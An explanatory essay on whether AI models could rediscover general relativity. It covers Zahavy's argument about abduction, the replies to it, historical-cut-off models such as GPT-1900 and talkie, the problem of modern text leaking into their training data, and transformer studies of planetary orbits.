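By 1911 physicists also had special relativity itself, including the equivalence of mass and energy. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single four-dimensional spacetime. Observers in relative motion disagree about the distance and the time between two events, but they agree on one combination of them:

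*s*² = *c*²*t*² − *x*² − *y*² − *z*²

They also had the idea that led Einstein to general relativity. In 1907, while writing a review article, he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any weight, and that anything the person let go of would float alongside. He concluded that a uniform gravitational field is physically equivalent to acceleration, a claim known as the equivalence principle. In a closed laboratory accelerating upwards in deep space, objects released together from the same height would hit the floor at the same time, as they do on Earth. The principle explains why all bodies fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, they do so only because inertial mass, which resists acceleration, happens to equal gravitational mass, on which gravity acts.

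The principle also implies that gravity bends light, since a light ray crossing the accelerating laboratory would appear to curve towards the floor. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity later predicted about twice that angle.

The training data of a model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore include Einstein's starting idea. So would the training data of a model with Hassabis's alternative cut-off of 1910, because the 1907 review was already in print. Either model would only have to recognize that the idea was important and build a theory on it.

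Zahavy believes language models can't come up with the equivalence principle, but neither this task nor the 1901 one requires them to. Only the version Hassabis described to Fridman does, because it has a cut-off of 1900 and asks the model to find both special and general relativity. A model could fail that test at so many other steps that failure would be little evidence that it can't come up with the equivalence principle. A cut-off of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better, since the training data would include special relativity but not the equivalence principle.

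### From the equivalence principle to the field equations

Einstein needed eight more years to turn the principle into a theory. He had reason to look for one, because in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light.

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which the speed of light varied from place to place but space still followed Euclid's geometry. A rotating disc, which Paul Ehrenfest had discussed in 1909, suggested that this geometry was wrong. Rulers laid along the rim of the disc shrink because they move lengthwise, but rulers laid along its radius do not, so someone on the disc measures a circumference greater than π times the diameter. If Euclid's geometry fails under acceleration, and gravity is equivalent to acceleration, it should fail under gravity too.

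Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had developed in the nineteenth century. In this mathematics Minkowski's fixed formula becomes a general one:

d*s*² = Σ *g*ᵢₖ d*x*ᵢ d*x*ₖ

The quantities *g*ᵢₖ, together called the metric, determine distances and times near each point. Einstein replaced Newton's single gravitational potential with the ten independent quantities among them. A freely falling body follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime, so gravity is no longer a force.

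He then needed an equation for how matter produces the curvature. In Newton's theory, the density of matter *ρ* determines the gravitational potential *φ* through the equation ∇²*φ* = 4π*Gρ*. Einstein replaced the density with the stress-energy tensor, a table of quantities for energy, momentum and pressure. He needed a measure of curvature for the other side of the equation. The equation also had to be non-linear, because a gravitational field contains energy and so must itself produce gravity.

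By early 1913 Einstein and Grossmann had found nearly the right measure of curvature, but they rejected it because they thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law of gravity in weak, unchanging fields. Zahavy explains that they had made a wrong assumption about what such fields look like. They instead published a clumsier theory, usually known as the *Entwurf* (German for "sketch"), whose equations did not hold in all coordinate systems.

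Einstein defended it for two years and gave it up in 1915. It gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, it could not handle rotation properly, and his proof that its equations were the only possible ones turned out to be faulty. He went back to equations that hold in every coordinate system and presented four papers in four weeks that November. The last contained the final equations:

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ

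The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, the right side describes matter and energy, and *κ* is a constant that depends on *G* and *c*. The term with ½ makes the equations consistent with conservation of energy and momentum.

### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this shift. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier showed that part of it remained unexplained, and later astronomers put that part at about 43 arcseconds per century.

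In general relativity the Sun's curvature of spacetime moves the perihelion, on each orbit, by an extra angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

Here *GM*, the gravitational constant times the Sun's mass, is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s². The average radius of the orbit, *a*, is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ m, and *e*, a measure of how stretched the ellipse is, equals 0.2056. The top of the fraction comes to 2.50 × 10²¹ and the bottom to 4.98 × 10²⁷, so the angle is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury orbits the Sun every 87.97 days, or 415.2 times a century, so the angle adds up to 43.0 arcseconds per century.

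Nobody had adjusted the theory to get this number. The number also distinguishes general relativity from other theories of gravity at the time, such as the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström's.

| Theory | Extra movement of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|
| Newton, without a hidden planet | 0 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann's *Entwurf*, 1913 | 18 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 |
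| Observed | about 43 |

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy writes that he looked into the question because Hassabis had called scientific invention the highest form of creativity. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the resulting paper as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

He begins with a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line at the bottom represents experience, E. A curved arrow, the jump J, rises from it to a system of axioms, A, which are the basic assumptions of a theory. Scientists deduce particular statements, S, from the axioms and check them against experience. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, an article on human judgement in AI-assisted research, explain that Einstein saw no logical path from experience to the axioms and thought scientists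 reached them by intuition.

Zahavy then asks which kind of reasoning could make the jump. He uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference, which differ in what they start from and what they arrive at. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans.

| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | All the beans in this bag are white and these are from the bag, so these are white |
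| Induction | Case and result | Rule | These beans are from this bag and are white, so all the beans in it are probably white |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case | All the beans in this bag are white and these are white, so perhaps these are from the bag |

In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction, since they learn patterns from vast amounts of text, and are quickly mastering deduction, as their success with mathematical proofs shows. He argues that Einstein could not have reached the equivalence principle by either method. There was too little data for induction, and deduction starts from a theory's axioms, so it cannot produce them. That leaves abduction, and he says language models are "structurally incapable" of the form of it that science needs.

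Zahavy concedes that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. He thinks it might also detect that Maxwell's fixed speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as a program flags faulty code, and might have found the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. So a model that took the equivalence principle from Einstein's own papers could pass Hassabis's 1911 test without refuting Zahavy. It would still have to come up with the idea of using the metric as the gravitational field, which Einstein did only in 1912.

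According to Zahavy, Einstein made the jump by manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by manipulating a physical or imagined model of something. Einstein imagined being inside the accelerating laboratory and noticed that it would feel just like standing on Earth. A language model has never felt anything fall, and Zahavy says it works with words about gravity without access to what they refer to.

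The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abduction in Peirce's original sense is everyday reasoning, such as inferring a disease from its symptoms. Zahavy cites a test of abduction that AI systems already take, ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. He says that this test leaves out physical simulation. He is therefore claiming that language models lack one kind of abduction, the kind that reaches a new physical principle through imagined experience.

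### Scarce data and discovery as compression

Zahavy also criticizes the view that discovery is a kind of compression, which he attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. On this view, scientists look for the shortest description that accounts for what they observe, and enjoy finding a shorter one. A standard way to make this precise is to add a theory's length to the length of the data it leaves unexplained, and to prefer the theory with the smallest total. Kepler's laws do well by this measure because a few short formulas replace long tables of planetary positions.

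Zahavy argues that this cannot explain general relativity, because Newton's theory left almost nothing unexplained. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and the only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. An AI trained to reduce its errors would have found hardly any to reduce. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, it would presumably have proposed an extra planet, as the astronomers did.

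Adding a planet increases the total length only slightly. Six numbers describe an orbit and a seventh gives the mass, while curved spacetime needs a whole branch of mathematics. Vulcan was also a reasonable guess, since Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In Peirce's terms, the guess was a straightforward abduction from Newton's rule and a surprising result to a new case.

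But Zahavy overstates how little Einstein had to go on. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the disappointing 18 arcseconds in the table. He did not arrive at the equivalence principle by studying Mercury, but for most of those eight years he had a number that his theories had to match. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also evidence. A theory with one kind of mass is shorter than a theory with two that always happen to be equal, so someone looking for compression had a reason to investigate that equality.

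Zahavy anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that Einstein may have been simplifying the ideas of physics, if not its data, but says the simplicity is visible only afterwards. Before reaching general relativity, Einstein tried equations he later abandoned and a theory more complicated than Newton's. This is a good objection to a system that improves a theory by small steps and keeps only those that help at once, but a weaker one to using compression to judge finished theories. General relativity predicts Mercury's orbit correctly with no new adjustable numbers, while explaining the orbit with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, takes seven, and astronomers never found the planet. However, a system has to write down general relativity before it can give the theory a good score.

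### World models as a remedy

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a physically consistent world model to imagine with. Video generators such as Google DeepMind's Veo show an apple falling because apples usually fall in the videos used to train them. Genie, another of the company's systems, generates scenes that a user or an AI agent can act in. Zahavy considers this an important advance because, to carry out Einstein's thought experiment, an AI would have to be able to cut the cable of an imaginary lift and observe what happens inside. He expects later systems of this type to serve as a laboratory for thought experiments.

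The proposal fits Hassabis's view of imagination as a kind of simulation, but it is incomplete. An accurate simulation of Newton's physics would show objects in an accelerating lift falling together, exactly as they do under gravity, but Newton could have worked that out himself. Einstein's contribution was to declare that the match was exact and held for everything, including light and clocks, though nobody had yet observed this for light or clocks. A simulator can't confirm that, because its designers or training data determine how its light behaves. A world model might help a system notice the similarity, but the system would still have to decide that the similarity is a law of nature.

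*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) also recommends world models, but ones trained on many kinds of scientific measurement. Having to predict both the orbits of planets and the bending of light by gravity, using one internal representation, might push a system towards something like general relativity. This could well work for future physics, but as an account of Einstein's discovery it assumes data that he did not have in 1915, because astronomers first measured the bending of starlight in 1919.

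Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that simulation in mathematics would have to take a different form. His argument therefore does little to support Hassabis's claim that AI can't produce deep mathematical conjectures. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up his question for mathematics. It describes four routes to new mathematical content and leaves open whether all of them are forms of abduction.

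### Replies about the need for a body

Several published replies deny that new theories depend on bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises one that Yong Zheng-Xin wrote in August 2026. Yong points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman treated gravity as the effect of a particle, the graviton, and asked what properties it must have. Physicists classify particles by their spin. A graviton with spin 0 would give a theory like Nordström's, in which gravity does not bend light, and one with spin 1 would make masses repel each other, as like charges do. Spin 2 is the next possibility, and making a theory of massless spin-2 particles consistent leads to general relativity.

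That derivation doesn't use a falling observer, so general relativity can be reached without one. But Feynman used quantum field theory, which physicists developed after 1925, and he knew what answer he was looking for. His derivation therefore doesn't show that a model could have found an equally direct route in 1911.

Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as another counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a new constant. He reached this idea without imagining himself in any physical situation. Balani and Panda say he was reacting to the absurd implication of classical physics that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. Historians generally say that Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements and then introduced the energy units to derive it, and that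 the infinite energy became a famous problem only later. So he relied on data more than Balani and Panda allow, though they are right that he needed no bodily simulation.

They have their own theory of what language models lack. A thinker gives up a basic rule, they argue, only when being wrong takes extra physical energy, and a language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. They cite tests of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which answered every familiar question correctly but only 17 per cent of the questions that required extrapolation. The average uncertainty in its choice of words was almost the same for both kinds of question. This is evidence that an older model did not detect when questions were beyond its ability, but it doesn't show that errors must take extra energy before a system can give up a rule. A separate program can reject a bad theory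 using little energy, and developers can use the rejection to retrain the model.

Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that a body is one way to reach a new hypothesis but not the only way. A good diagram or notation can make a hidden similarity visible, so that whoever sees it can infer that two things with different names are the same, which Farmer calls identity abduction. In Farmer's example, an AI model looked at a figure from work on gravitational waves, proposed that its mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the match. He presents this as a single example and does not claim that current models are creative in general. The equivalence principle may itself be an inference of this type, as Balani and Panda suggest, since it identifies gravity with acceleration.

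Other researchers have turned Zahavy's claim into an experiment. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests fourteen models on the first two, using 259 problems. Each problem states conditions that rule out the answer that comes naturally to the model. Several models dropped that answer and found a correct one. That is part of what Einstein did when he gave up universal time, but he also had to come up with the conditions, which the experimenters gave to the models.

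The sociologist Harry Collins gives a different reason for doubting AI in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He thinks discovery requires belonging to a community of scientists who invent new language for problems they did not foresee. He thinks computers do well in closed spaces, where people have already agreed what counts as data. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws but worked from data that already fitted them. Einstein's career partly supports Collins, since Einstein depended on Grossmann for the mathematics of curvature. But in 1905 Einstein was working in a patent office and knew Lorentz's and Poincaré's ideas mainly from reading. If reading can make someone part of a scientific community, it's not obvious why a language model has to be outside it.

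### Whether language models are unable to make the leap

Zahavy gives good reasons to think that training a model to predict past text does not directly teach it to find new principles, but he does not show that such a model cannot find one. A system's training objective doesn't fully determine what it can do, and a language model can be part of a larger system that searches for ideas and checks them. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe the limit he proposes as debated, because laboratories have since confirmed some AI-generated hypotheses, although none of those was a new basic principle of physics.

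In one sense, a language model can state the equivalence principle. It gives every possible next word some probability, so it will eventually produce any sentence if it generates enough text. Suppose the principle takes 20 words. If a model with a 1906 training cut-off gave each correct word a probability of one in ten, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts, far too many to run. At one in three, it would need about 3.5 billion, which a large computer system could manage. A modest improvement in a model's predictions can therefore make an infeasible search feasible.

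Something then has to pick the right sentence out of the 3.5 billion. If a check wrongly passed only one bad idea in a million, some 3,500 bad ideas would remain. Shalyt and colleagues consider this selection the real obstacle. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write, and the hard part is judging which new idea will be worth years of work. The best physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write down how they do it, so models have little text to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues conclude that AI does not lack creativity, by which they mean the ability to produce unexpected ideas. The judgement they find missing is what Hassabis calls taste, so they disagree with him mostly about what the word "creativity" means.

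Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, could in principle teach some of this judgement without text to copy, as AlphaZero's training did for board games. Zahavy replies that the rules stay fixed in chess and mathematics, whereas Einstein had to change them. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a system could search for the rules too, by proposing temporary axioms, deducing their consequences with mathematical software, and treating every contradiction with known facts as an error to reduce. Physicists in 1913 could have supplied several such checks, requiring the theory to agree with Newton's in weak fields, conserve energy, and account for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

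Einstein used checks of this kind throughout. He began both special and general relativity from a conflict between existing theories, and in 1915 the requirement that his equations hold in all coordinates guided him. But consistency alone did not settle which theory was right. Nordström's theory also removed the conflict between gravity and special relativity, and did so more simply. Only observations could rule it out, and Mercury's orbit alone was not decisive, because astronomers could still attribute its anomaly to dust near the Sun.

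Checks can also mislead. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann tested almost the right equations against Newton's law and rejected them because of a mistake in the test. An automated system with the same mistake in its checking program would reject the correct theory every time. Einstein recovered because he kept returning to the problem for two years. Shalyt and colleagues doubt that current models would do the same, because their training favours what most experts find plausible, and a new theory usually looks wrong to most experts at first. They recommend building systems that can hold on to an unpopular idea while collecting evidence for and against it. These difficulties suggest that more training on ordinary text may not be enough for a language model to make the leap, though they don't make it impossible.

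### Whether the bottleneck is physics

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. General relativity belongs to the third kind. In July 2026 they could list AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They also consider an explanation unrelated to AI, that the era of simple theories that physicists can test by experiment is over. In that case, humans may not find another general relativity either.

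They think it is too early to conclude this, but the possibility matters for Hassabis's claim. Physicists completed the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, in the 1970s, and no deeper theory has won experimental support since, so AI's failure to produce one is weak evidence that it lacks creativity. Some subjects may not have a simple theory to find. Shalyt and colleagues note that physicists have often succeeded by studying one scale at a time, for example by ignoring atoms when they calculate orbits. In many materials and most living things, the scales can't be separated this way, and accurate prediction without a simple explanation may be the best anyone can do.

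Shalyt and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by testing AI systems where a simple theory certainly exists. Researchers could build artificial worlds with hidden laws, or train a model only on texts from before a known discovery, as Hassabis suggests. If systems succeeded in both settings but still produced no new theory of the real world, the obstacle would seem more likely to lie in physics than in the AI systems.

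## Experiments that ask models to rediscover physics

Several researchers have tried parts of Hassabis's relativity test. They train a historical language model, using only text from before a chosen year, and test whether it can reach ideas published later. *Nature* reported on these attempts in 2026. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a summary of that report in *Science and Technology Daily*, AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. Other researchers instead test models on simulated worlds with their own laws.

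A historical model has to be trained from scratch, because knowledge of relativity can't simply be removed from a modern model. Hayk Grigorian, a college student, gave this reason for training small models only on Victorian sources, according to *College student's "time travel" AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history*. He used more than 7,000 books, legal documents and newspapers published in London between 1800 and 1875. His tokenizer, the program that splits text into the words and word pieces (tokens) that a model processes, also leaves out modern vocabulary.

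### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, applied the same approach to physics. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. The versions he released as GPT-1900 have 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The base model was trained on 22 billion tokens.

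Hla then continued the training on physics texts, fine-tuned the model on example answers and finished with reinforcement learning. In the version he describes in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model received evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay during this last stage, and had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not account for it. The training method, REINFORCE, scores the model's answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

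This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and version 11 later did best. The 0.58 is probably a little too high, because Hla chose the copy of the model from training step 385, where its score peaked, and picking the best of many copies on the same questions favours lucky results. The questions concern contradictions in old physics, so the score doesn't mean that the model found a new theory 58 per cent of the time.

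The model failed in most cases. It imitated the phrasing of its sources but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were related. Its most promising answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

This resembles Einstein's proposal of 1905 that light consists of independent packets of energy, but Einstein also stated how much energy each packet has, namely Planck's unit *hν*. If an electron needs energy *W* to escape from the metal, the most it can have left afterwards is

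*K* = *hν* − *W*

In sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of red light has about 1.8 electronvolts, so red light releases no electrons however bright it is. A packet of violet light has 3.1 electronvolts, so it can release an electron with up to 0.8 electronvolts of kinetic energy. These results don't follow from the model's remark about pulses.

Pulses were not a new idea either. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether, and the model's training data, which covered the physics of that decade, may well have included his explanation. If so, the model applied a known idea to another kind of radiation. The guess was sensible, and Hassabis admires this sort of borrowing in great scientists, but the model did not develop it.

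The model also had less to work with than Einstein did, because its training data ended before Planck's work of December 1900. Hla's *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters, comes closer to Einstein's position because it was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, including accounts of Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory.

### How much the prompts gave away

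Hla gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, so the prompt already contained the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take. Even if the model had produced a complete theory of gravity, that would have shown only that it could develop Einstein's idea.

The photoelectric prompt reveals less of the answer, but still a good deal. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light releases more electrons without making them faster. A prompt that includes this result gives the model evidence from after its cut-off. Presenting the result as a contradiction reveals even more, because Lenard himself saw no reason to give up the wave theory. He thought light merely triggered the release of electrons that already had their energy inside the atom. Einstein's main argument for packets of light came from the statistics of heat radiation, and the photoelectric effect was one of three applications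 he offered. Someone who gives a model the photoelectric effect and tells it that the old physics fails has already picked out the evidence that turned out to matter.

The scoring can also give the model hints. A judge who knows modern physics may prefer answers that sound like it, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common. A model could therefore move towards the idea of the photon without being trained on any modern documents.

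Some versions may also have been trained on modern documents. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a stricter version, mentions that the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900. Hla trained the stricter version from a separate base model to avoid this. An encouraging answer from the standard versions is therefore weak evidence of discovery.

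### Talkie, a model with a 1930 cut-off

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

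Talkie can't be used for the relativity test because physicists had already been writing about relativity for 25 years by 1930. The team proposes testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far the team has published early measurements of the model's abilities but no attempt at a major discovery.

One measurement concerned the future. The team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising talkie found each one. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, its surprise in bits per byte is

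−log₂ *p* / (length of the text in bytes)

An increase of 0.1 bits per byte on a 100-byte description adds 10 bits, which makes the text about 1,000 times less probable. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as expected of a model with no information about the future. But a description of a 1960s event may be surprising either because nobody could have foreseen the event or because the description contains new names and words.

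Another test asked historical models to write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, though larger historical models did somewhat better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had apparently understood that decoding reverses encoding. The model did generalise to an unfamiliar subject, but this was a very small step compared with devising a new theory.

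### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's answers include some information that its training data was meant to exclude, such as the existence of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

Misdated documents are one way that later text gets into the training data. The team selects texts by their recorded dates, so if a library catalogue files a 1955 volume of a journal under the year the journal began, the whole volume enters the training data as if it were old. A correct date doesn't always help, because a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for short sequences of words that don't belong to the period. Such a filter can catch a page that mentions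 the United Nations, but it may miss a later idea expressed in old-fashioned words.

Even a small amount of leaked modern text can spoil a test. If one in 10,000 of talkie's training tokens were modern, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books. One popular book about relativity could be enough to teach a model the main ideas.

Leaked knowledge can also look like a guess. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 but dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935 instead of 1933. This knowledge clearly leaked, because nobody could deduce Roosevelt's presidency. A partly memorised sentence about gravity bending light would be harder to recognise as leakage, and an examiner could easily mistake it for insight. Leakage therefore casts doubt on a model's successes but not on its failures.

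Modern knowledge can also enter at two later stages, transcription and conversational training. Older programs for converting scanned pages into text make many errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on their output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Modern AI transcribers make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are building their own. They used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to teach talkie to hold a conversation, but then had a modern model, Claude, grade its replies. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the list format of modern web articles.

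### How much weaker a historical model is

The main problem with these experiments is that little text survives from before 1901, and a model trained on so little is far weaker than the systems Hassabis is talking about. Developers rarely publish how much text they use to train their newest models, but Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The last column of the table shows that number divided by each historical model's total.

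| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Training tokens | Llama 3's tokens as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | about 680 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion | about 375 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | about 58 |
| Talkie's planned successor | 1930 | Not announced | More than 1 trillion | less than 15 |

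The gap in computing power is even wider. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. By this rule, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 1,800 times as much computation as talkie and more than 80,000 times as much as Machina Mirabilis. Llama 3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models also go through long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which no historical model has had.

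To control for the effect of old text, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. So training on old text doesn't seem to ruin a model, and size probably explains more of the gap between talkie and current systems than old text does.

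The team estimates that it can gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A collection that stops at 1901 or 1911 would be smaller. It would also need texts in German, French and Dutch, the languages in which Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein published most of the relevant work. Talkie's text is mostly English, though the team plans to add other languages.

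Machina Mirabilis's failure is therefore very weak evidence about what a current model could do. A model of its size would struggle with university physics even if its training data included the textbooks. Hassabis predicts that today's systems would fail the relativity test, and he may be right, but nobody has given the test to a system that capable.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

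Researchers can avoid the shortage by using simulated data, because a computer can generate as much as they want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues, including the MIT professor Sendhil Mullainathan, used simulated data to study the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton explained those paths by the force of gravity. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the force behind them.

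They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, producing 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on these numbers alone to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The team next fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this as

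*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. For our own solar system, the model received one per cent of the true forces as examples and predicted the rest poorly. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the team used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws.

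| Sample | Force proportional to | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² | Yes |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) | No |

None of these makes physical sense, and three leave out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

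The comparison model had an advantage, though. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals little about that mass, because heavy and light planets fall towards a star at the same rate. The transformer was given only positions, so it was unlikely to get the full force right. This doesn't explain the missing distances, which it could have calculated from the positions.

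The team found a likely reason for the failure when they repeated their tests on the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always made legal moves but often reconstructed the board incorrectly. Many of the incorrect boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had tracked little beyond what they needed to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues left the small gravitational pulls between planets out of their planetary data, so every orbit was an ellipse. The planetary model could likewise predict orbits well by extending the curve, without representing force.

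*Science and Technology Daily* dates this work to July 2026, but the experiment it describes matches the paper from July 2025. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether AI has made the leap from prediction to understanding ("have they done it so far?"), not whether it is capable of doing so.

### What the planetary model was missing

*The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) questions the method, arguing that fine-tuning a model to examine it can damage the physics it has already learned. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by examining the original planetary model without retraining it. They still found that the model lacked an accurate map of space, so it could not work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

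They traced the gap to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. To the untrained model, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two, and it had to learn from examples which were close together. In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map grew with the number of bins *V* and shrank with the amount of data *D*, roughly as

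error ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins made the error about 2.5 times as large, so doubling the data as well did not quite offset the increase.

Liu and colleagues gave the model plain numbers for coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up over a long prediction. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also let it see only the last few positions instead of the whole path, its internal workings came to represent Newton's forces.

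The last change works because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM***r**(*t*)Δ*t*² / *r*³

where *M* is the mass of the star. The first two terms carry the planet forward in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the star. The formula uses only the last two positions. A model that sees the whole path can fit an ellipse instead, but two points are too few to draw one reliably, and the force becomes the easier thing to learn.

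So the failure in 2025 came at least partly from one design rather than from a limit on what transformers can learn. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose their changes. The assumption that the immediate future depends only on the immediate past holds for much of physics, so it doesn't reveal the law of gravity. Still, people supplied that assumption, and it was a large part of what separated Newton's approach from Kepler's.

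### Invented worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can also test current language models this way if the laws are new to the models. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model investigates a simulated world of moving bodies whose laws differ considerably from textbook physics. Over several rounds, it proposes experiments and sees the results. It must then describe the laws in words and in code. The researchers check how well the code predicts new motions, and a language model compares the explanation with an expert's description of the true law.

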